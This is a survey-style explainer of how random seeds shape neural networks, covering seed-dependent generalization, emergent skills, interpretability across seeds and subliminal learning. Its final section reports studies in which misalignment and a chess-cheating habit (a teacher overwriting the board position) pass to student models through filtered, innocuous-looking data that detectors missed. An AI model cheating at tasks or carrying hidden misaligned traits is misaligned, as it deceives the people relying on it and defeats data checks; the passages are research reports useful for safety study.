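McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, built a task of this kind for recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" In every training question, the auxiliary verb that had to move to the front was both the main auxiliary and the first one in the statement, so the networks could learn to move either the main auxiliary or the first one.

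The two rules give different results for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" McCoy and colleagues tested the networks on sentences like this and counted how often their output began with the main auxiliary.

Each architecture was trained 100 times with different seeds. One simple recurrent architecture with attention had a median accuracy of 100% on ordinary test sentences, but its first-word accuracy on the new sentences ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the seed. Copies with the same architecture, trained on the same task, therefore differed in which of the two rules they mostly followed. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

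Agents trained to act in an environment can differ in the same way. In a simplified maze game, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. They then gave the agents a choice between a green line, which matched the original target's shape, and a yellow gem, which matched its colour. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and agents of both kinds could be equally good at reaching their target.

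Part of the explanation is how computers represent colour. Each image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent could learn to find the yellow line from either channel, and training gave it no reason to prefer one. The agents' choices between red and green lines partly predicted whether they preferred the green line to the yellow gem.

Some seed effects are rare. When the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still fully able to reach its target. If one in 512 is the true rate, a study with ten seeds would have about a 2% chance of including such an agent.

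### Skills that only some seeds acquire

Seeds can also determine whether a model learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models formed two groups, one that solved most of the longer problems and one that failed most of them, with few in between.

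The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump in ability if the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next size happened to succeed. But models with only one layer never solved the longer problems, however wide they were.

Training large language models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from an existing model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They did this with 80 different sets of random values for each mixture.

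When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to 0%. With a 10% share, some copies still scored close to 0%, while others reached 25% or more. Above a 20% share, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model failed to answer in the required form. The seed mattered most when there was just enough data for some copies to learn the format. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format with every seed when the share was 10%.

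The two groups also appeared in the loss, which can take any value, so they do not result only from scoring answers as right or wrong. Because most of the Qwen2.5 network was the same in every copy, the experiment may understate how much fully independent training runs would differ.

### Whether initialization leaves a lasting trace

The untrained transformers described earlier already favoured certain tokens, depending on their seed. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, tested whether any of this remains after training. Their method compares two models as follows:

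1. Give both models the same random inputs, made of random vectors in place of token embeddings.
2. Find the outputs with the lowest average scores in each model, and keep those that are on both lists.
3. For each of these outputs, rank the random inputs by how strongly they favour it, and measure how well the two models' rankings agree.
4. Test whether the agreement is greater than it would be between two sets of random numbers.

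The method focuses on the lowest-scoring outputs because training changes them in a more stable way than the highest-scoring ones.

Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds. Each trained model matched its own untrained starting point (p < 0.01, meaning unrelated models would agree this closely less than 1% of the time), but models from different seeds did not match. Even when Li and colleagues trained the models on identical data in the same order, none matched another seed's starting point, so the match must come from the starting weights.

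The trace is very weak. In one experiment, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a model and its starting point was about 0.006, which means that the two models put a pair of random inputs in the same order 50.3% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance. A difference this small is detectable only over thousands of inputs, and it doesn't show that the starting weights affect the model's behaviour in any way a user would notice.

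The method can't identify a seed from text alone, because it needs the model's logits or internal vectors and another model to compare them with. It also recognised models fine-tuned from Llama 2, including one trained on a further 500 billion tokens, but those models inherited Llama 2's trained weights as well as its random starting point. Tong and colleagues point out that recognising a fine-tuned model is much easier than recognising a seed.

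Suzuki and colleagues trained some of their models on 1 trillion tokens and found that text from models with different seeds became harder to tell apart as training went on. This happened both when the models differed only in their starting weights and when they differed only in the order of their training data.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* approaches the question with image classifiers instead of language models. It varies the scale of the starting weights, meaning how large the random values are, and measures how much this changes the final accuracy:

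memory = highest average accuracy − lowest average accuracy

Each accuracy figure is an average over ten seeds at one scale. The effect of scale depended on the training method. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all the networks had learned the training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 percentage points. With well-tuned gradient descent that included weight decay, there was no gap.

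Weight decay shrinks the starting values here, as it does the embeddings of absent tokens. In a trained weight, the updates are added to what remains of the starting value. The early updates also depended on that value, so it can still affect the weight after it has decayed away.

These results do not contradict *SeedPrints*. Averaging over ten seeds removes the differences between individual seeds, so the image experiments show whether the effect of the starting weights' scale lasts through training, not whether the effect of the seed does. A network could also reach the same accuracy from every starting point and still have a correlation of 0.006 with the one it started from.

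### From cause to mechanism

If two training runs differ only in their seed and produce different models, the seed is probably the cause, but Bethard notes that the same seed can also give different results on the same software, especially on graphics processors. Repeating a run with the same seed shows how much of the variation is not due to the seed.

Knowing that the seed caused a difference does not explain how. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in the PolyPythias models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. One task was to continue a repeated sequence by predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The training step at which they learned it varied widely between seeds.

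In each successful run, Baherwani and colleagues looked for the first checkpoint that gave the right answer. The probability of that answer typically jumped between the previous checkpoint and this one. At the same time, some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following a clear pattern. One head attended to the previous token, and another found the token to copy.

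To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers copied them from the successful checkpoint into the earlier one without changing its weights. Copying the patterns of the 16 most important heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

Experiments on a simpler task, for which the researchers knew the correct pattern, supported this account. Small transformers learned parts of the task suddenly, and the order and timing depended on the seed. When the researchers built the correct pattern into the attention layer, the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The slow part of training was finding the pattern, and the seed affected how long that took. The experiments do not show what about a given set of starting weights makes the search short or long. In the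 PolyPythias models, the cause could also be the data order, which changes with every seed.

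## Whether an internal explanation holds for another seed

Researchers usually develop an internal explanation by studying one trained copy of a model. To see whether it holds more widely, they can train the same architecture from another seed and look for the same parts. They first need a way to tell when two parts are the same, because networks that differ only in the order of their parts can have very different weights.

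### Relabelling and real differences

A hidden neuron in an MLP adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function and passes the result on through its output weights. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and keep their own weights, the weight matrices change but the network's outputs stay the same. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for 10 neurons.

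Three tiny networks show how a relabelling differs from a new mechanism. All three compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Network A: h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

Network B: h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₂ = ReLU(a + b), output = −2h₁ + h₂

Network C: h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

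| Inputs a, b | Output of all three | h₁, h₂ in A | h₁, h₂ in B | h₁, h₂ in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

B is A with its neurons swapped. Both count the ones and then cancel the count if there are two. C has one neuron that detects a without b and another that detects b without a. No reordering turns A into C, because the inputs 1, 1 activate both neurons in A and neither in C. A and C can also give different outputs for inputs outside the four cases in the table. For a = 2 and b = 0, A outputs 0 and C outputs 2.

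Two networks can differ only in how their parts are ordered, so researchers match the parts before comparing them. They can pair neurons that are active on the same text, or vectors that point in similar directions. Attention heads in the same layer can swap places without changing the layer's output, because the layer adds up their outputs. Moving a head to a different layer does change the network, because the head then receives different input.

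### Neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will correlate to some extent by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

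excess correlation = best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons

They averaged this over the four models and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, but the share is small for models with the same architecture and training data.

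Most universal neurons had a role that was easy to describe. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to medical text or to a comma in the previous token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early, more than 80% of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next, and ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

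The models were more alike in which layers contained neurons with certain roles. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years, became more common from about the middle layer onwards. Close to the output, neurons that lower the probability of such a group became more common instead. Gurnee and colleagues found this by examining the effects of all neurons, most of which have no close counterpart in another seed.

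### Features

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that ideally has a single meaning. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a language model. Its encoder picks a few features from a large dictionary, and its decoder adds them up to approximate the original vector:

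x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time.

An SAE has its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only this seed between SAEs trained on the same language model and data. They paired the features of two SAEs once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

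Many of the unmatched features seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Because the language model was the same throughout, these differences come from the SAEs. SAEs trained on two different language models could therefore differ even if the models worked the same way.

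Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs can be much more consistent. With TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each input, they reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features. This does not necessarily conflict with the lower figures. If half the pairs matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass a threshold of 0.7.

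Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two SAEs must find the same features, apart from their order and scale. Each activation vector must be an exact sum of at most k features, no two different combinations of k features may give the same vector, and the data must be varied enough. In their test on artificial data with 16 known features, TopK SAEs recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But on real language models, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs were less stable than standard ones.

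Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got the same result with many more seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and about 52% of the features in an SAE reappeared in at least 95% of the others. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the others. In a standard SAE with similar sparsity, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but it reproduced the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

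Removing unstable features damaged the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features were also more likely to concern spelling. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them and 11% of the stable ones.

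Although the unstable features differed between seeds, together they covered much the same subspace, just as two people can draw axes at different angles on the same sheet of paper. To test whether choosing different directions within a shared subspace could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

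A convincing description of a feature is not evidence that another seed would find it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, very few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Good reconstruction is not sufficient evidence either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 2B almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

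### Attention heads

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main version of Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 directed 76% of its attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settled its meaning. Ablating this head and another in the same layer made the model worse at separating the meanings.

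In each of nine copies of Pythia-14M trained with different seeds, attention to the informative word increased most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest, so the copies differ by more than the numbering of heads within a layer.

Rivière and Trott did not repeat the ablations on the other seeds, so the evidence that these heads do the same job is their attention pattern. The job may be simpler than it looks, because the strongest head in the main model seems to attend mainly to the previous token, which was always the informative one in the original sentences. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mostly to "of".

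Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The seeds differed in both starting weights and data order. Like the PolyPythias models described earlier, this model uses previous-token heads and induction heads to continue repeated sequences. The previous-token heads are in the first layer, and the induction heads, which find the token to copy, are in the second. The model also has a head that attends to the current token. Each layer has eight heads, numbered 0 to 7.

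| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The head numbers are only labels, because heads in the same layer can swap places. The seeds do differ in how many heads share a role. Seeds 1 and 4 use two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while seeds 2 and 3 use one of each.

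Wang and colleagues also measured how each head affects the prediction of particular tokens, using a measure called susceptibility. They made small random changes to a head's weights and looked at the changes that made the model worse overall. If those changes also made a given token less likely, the head supports that token, and if they made it more likely, the head suppresses it. With 16 heads, each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities, which the researchers turned into a two-dimensional map that places tokens with similar values close together.

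The maps for the four seeds looked very similar. Beginnings of words, ends of words and repeated sequences each appeared in about the same region, and every map had a "fin" of spaces that followed other spaces. The fin formed differently across seeds. Some of its tokens split off from the main body during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4.

The map depends on distances between lists of susceptibilities, and reordering the heads does not change those distances. The map can therefore show that the heads divide up the work similarly across seeds, but not which head does what. The model has only 3 million weights, and Wang and colleagues examined seeds 2 to 4 less closely than seed 1.

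### Modular addition

Modular addition is the best-understood case, because researchers can write down the algorithms networks learn for it. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 7 + 8 = 3. In He and colleagues' account, each neuron learns a wave of a single frequency. At the lowest frequency, the network places the numbers 30° apart around a circle, so 7 is at θₐ = 210° and 8 is at θᵦ = 240°.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways for a network to get from these points to the sum. The Clock algorithm adds the angles, which gives 450°, or 90° after a full turn. That is the position of 3. For each possible answer c, the score is

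cos(θₐ + θᵦ − θ꜀)

which is 1 for the correct answer whichever two numbers the network adds.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 7 and 8, it lies at 225°, and doubling this angle again leads to 3. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line, much as if the circle were cut into slices. The score is

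|cos((θₐ − θᵦ) / 2)| × cos(θₐ + θᵦ − θ꜀)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes the correct answer's score 0.97 for 7 + 8 but 0.26 for 7 + 0. For 7 + 1, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. A network that uses this algorithm therefore needs several frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

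The two algorithms differ in more than labelling, and a researcher can tell them apart by checking whether the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues found both in networks trained on the same data. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could determine which one it learned, and some networks ran both in parallel.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider class of operations that includes modular addition. The networks all used solutions from one mathematical family, but it depended on the seed which members a network used and in what order it learned them. In modular addition, the members correspond to frequencies, and a modulus of 113 allows 56 of them. The same formula describes a network that uses frequency 5 and one that uses frequency 7 once the frequency is changed, but neither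 network is a reordering of the other. Gurnee and colleagues cite this work as "mixed evidence" on whether networks converge on the same mechanisms.

### Several explanations of one network

Each comparison so far has relied on the assumption that a network has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

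The researchers first found all 85 circuits that give the right answers on their own, with the rest of the network removed. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activity. Each circuit had about 536 valid assignments on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that could implement them. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so this causal test did not single out one explanation.

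Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

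Differences between seeds are harder to interpret because of non-identifiability, which means that more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour in a single model. If an analysis finds different circuits in two copies, the copies may work differently, or both may contain both circuits and the search may have found a different one each time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a simple example to show that more tests can decide between explanations that fit equally well. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation based on B alone cannot predict. Doing the same to B rules out A alone, leaving only the explanation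 with both nodes. When such tests are unavailable, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

Studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) analysed Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found circuits that had different components but could replace one another without changing the behaviour. On this view, circuits that look different are often versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and concludes that evidence from circuits does not hold up when these choices change. The paper names interchangeable circuits as the strongest objection to its design, because if the search picks one of many circuits that behave identically, a changed result may show only which circuit it picked.

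*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that whether an internal explanation holds for another seed depends partly on the question put to the model. In models from three families, it tested every subset of groups of neurons that were sufficient to produce an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

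Another reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a network has no single true decomposition, and that different levels of description can serve different purposes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats interpretations as relative to a chosen level of abstraction. This explains why a neuron-level account and an algorithm-level account can both be right. But the problem Méloux and colleagues raised remains, because they fixed the purpose and the level of description and still found explanations that contradicted each other.

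Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if the aim is to predict or control a model, since several explanations can serve that aim equally well. Uniqueness matters more when a researcher claims to know which algorithm a network is running.

### The level that survives a change of seed

| Case | What changes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 neurons | Nearly all individual neurons | A few neurons with clear roles, and the layers in which some roles are common |
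| SAE features (only the SAE's seed changes) | Many individual features | The more important features, and the subspace that the unstable ones share |
| Heads for ambiguous words in Pythia-14M | The layer of the main head | The attention pattern and when it develops |
| Heads in the two-layer model | Which heads have a role, and how many | The roles and the overall division of work |
| Modular addition | The frequencies, and sometimes the algorithm | The family of solutions based on circles |

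Descriptions of individual components hold least well for another seed, descriptions of features hold better, and descriptions of families of algorithms hold best, partly because broader descriptions make fewer specific predictions. "The network places numbers on circles" is true of both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, but it does not predict that one of them will give 7 + 0 a weaker score than 7 + 8. A researcher who needs that prediction has to find out which algorithm the network trained from that seed uses, and one who wants to alter the computation also has to find the components again.

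## How a trait passes between models that share starting weights

Two models trained from different seeds can give similar answers while using different components. This difference matters in subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. The effect is much stronger when the student and teacher start from the same weights. A short calculus argument explains why shared starting weights are enough, but experiments in 2026 also found weak transfer without them.

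### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described the effect in July 2025. Their main experiment works as follows:

1. Give a language model a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
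3. Discard every reply that breaks a strict format, so that only numbers and punctuation remain.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. Ask the student many questions about its favourite animal.

Fine-tuning on any numbers might change how a model answers unrelated questions, so Cloud and colleagues also trained a control student on numbers that the same model generated without a system prompt. They compared both students with the original model.

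The study appeared in Nature in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), in the GPT-4.1 results the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student.

Students also acquired the trait from computer code and from chains of thought for mathematics problems. Harmful traits could pass between models as well as harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned one teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful answers. They kept only the chains of thought that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned, but a student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number sequences after the researchers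 had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

The filter might have missed some references to the trait. To check, Cloud and colleagues read many examples and used language models to classify the data. They also put examples into a model's prompt to test whether it would pick up the trait without being trained on them. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

The best evidence that the numbers contain no hidden message in ordinary language is that transfer depends on the student model. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the teacher's preference to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. Transfer also failed between most of the GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint. If any model could interpret the numbers, the choice of student should have mattered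 less. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gives the condition for transfer as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models", which is slightly looser than the preprint's wording.

### Reproductions and more complex traits

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment on open models, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning that the original study used. Each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and each student trained on 10,000 that passed the filter. The effect was clear in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

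Transfer also depended on the trait, and preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen control student gave Donald Trump as its answer about 0.06% of the time, while a student whose teacher was prompted to prefer Trump did so about 78% of the time. But Qwen students whose teachers were prompted to prefer elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers did.

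The training changed which animal Qwen names, but as a side effect it also changed how Qwen answers. Before the training, Qwen named a single animal, as requested, in about 99% of its answers. Afterwards it did so in only about half, and many of the other answers expressed the preference in some other form.

The effect can be very strong. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested for a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 answers per model. The original model chose cats 3.1% of the time, the control student 2.9% and the teacher's student 91.1%.

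Nature Asia notes that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that it was unclear whether complex ones would transfer. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested this. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. This model, the teacher, then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the researchers removed prompts and answers that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%.

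The Qwen model could already count letters somewhat, so the training may have strengthened an existing skill. To test whether a new skill could pass to a student, Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. No text on the internet describes this network, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student trained on unrelated text, and its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. The skill passed on only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student that saw only the teacher's text learned the required format of four numbers, but its numbers were no better than guesses.

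Conditional behaviour can transfer too. One teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Its students, which trained on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others. In another experiment, a teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities. The French rule also transferred through sampled numbers with 50 times as many examples, though more weakly.

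### Why shared weights are enough

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small step of imitation moves a student towards its teacher if the two started from the same weights. The core of the proof is a few lines long.

Let w₀ be the shared starting weights and f(w) the outputs of a network with weights w on the training inputs. The teacher has weights w₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For a small change, the outputs change roughly in proportion:

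f(w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(w₀) + JΔ

J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight. The student starts at w₀, and training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

L(w) = ½ |f(w) − f(w₀ + Δ)|²

At the start, the difference between the outputs is about −JΔ, so the gradient of L is about −JᵀJΔ. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, where η is the learning rate:

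student's step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with Δ. Leaving out η, which is positive, this gives

Δ · JᵀJΔ = (JΔ) · (JΔ) = |JΔ|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student does not move against the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. The squared length is zero only if, to a first approximation, the change does not affect the teacher's outputs on those inputs.

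The link to the trait takes one more line. Let T be a loss that is high when a model lacks the trait, for instance when it rarely answers "owl". Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on T, so that Δ = −ε∇T, where ε is the size of that step. The student's step then changes T by about

∇T · ηJᵀJΔ = −(η/ε) |JΔ|²

which is zero or negative. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore makes the answer "owl" more likely, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

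The smallest useful example has two weights. Let the output be w · x, and let the only training input be x = (1, 2), so that J is also (1, 2). If Δ = (0.1, 0), the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. The student moves along

JᵀJΔ = 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2)

Its inner product with Δ is 0.01, which is positive as expected. But the student changes the second weight twice as much as the first, although the teacher never changed the second weight. With a learning rate of 0.2, the student's weights change by (0.02, 0.04). Its output on the training input rises by 0.02 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.1, which matches the teacher exactly, so training stops.

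| Input | Change in teacher's output | Change in student's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), used in training | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| (1, 0) | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +0.04 |
| (1, −1) | +0.10 | −0.02 |

Suppose the trait is a high output on (1, 0). A gradient step that raises this output changes only the first weight, as Δ does, so the argument applies, and the student acquires a fifth of the trait. But the student's output also changes on (0, 1), where the teacher's didn't, and on (1, −1) it moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's. The argument shows that the student must move some way towards what the teacher was trained to do, but not that it faithfully copies the teacher's other changes.

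More varied training inputs make the copy better. If the student also trains on (2, −1), where the teacher's output is 0.2 higher, the second input adds 0.2 × (2, −1) = (0.4, −0.2) to the direction of the step. The total is (0.5, 0), which is exactly the teacher's direction.

The owl experiment departs from these assumptions in several ways. The student sees numbers sampled from the teacher's probabilities, not the probabilities. Sampling adds noise but on average pushes the student in the same direction. A system prompt also changes no weights, so the argument applies only if the prompt has an effect like that of a small weight change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such a prompt acts largely like a steering vector, which a small weight change can imitate. Finally, the argument covers only the first training step,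 while real training takes many.

### Why the argument fails for different weights

If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to the owl trait. Imitation will therefore change the student a great deal, and most of the change will be unrelated to the trait. A control student that imitates the same teacher model without the trait can account for the unrelated change.

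The remaining problem is that the same change in output can require opposite changes inside the two networks. Take a network with one internal value h and two outputs:

trait = a × h

number = b × h

The random starting weights a and b stay fixed, and training changes only h. In the teacher, a = 1 and b = 2. Training raises the teacher's h by 0.1, so its trait (a × h) rises by 0.1 and its number (b × h) rises by 0.2. A student with the same a and b can match the higher number only by raising its own h by 0.1, which also raises its trait by 0.1.

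Suppose a student from another seed has a = 1 and b = −2. Raising its number output by 0.2 requires lowering h by 0.1, which lowers the trait by 0.1. If the signs of a and b are random, the trait is equally likely to rise or fall in such a student.

In general, let r be the list of changes in the training outputs when a network takes a small step that strengthens the trait. In the example, r has the single entry a × b. With shared weights, the student's gain in the trait is proportional to r · r, which is never negative. With different weights, it is proportional to

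r(student) · r(teacher)

which can be positive, negative or close to zero. In the example it is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first student and −2 × 2 = −4 for the second.

Without shared starting weights, transfer is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible. Two networks trained on similar text might develop similar links between owls and numbers even if they started from different random weights, and then the product would tend to be positive. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initialization is necessary, provided that training on similar data does not produce the relevant structures by itself, which is an empirical question.

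"Starting weights" can mean a model's random initialization or the weights from which the teacher and student separate. The argument uses the second meaning. For a language model, these are usually the weights of a fully trained base model. Two base models that began from the same random initialization but saw the training data in a different order therefore don't share starting weights in this sense.

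### Learning digits from noise

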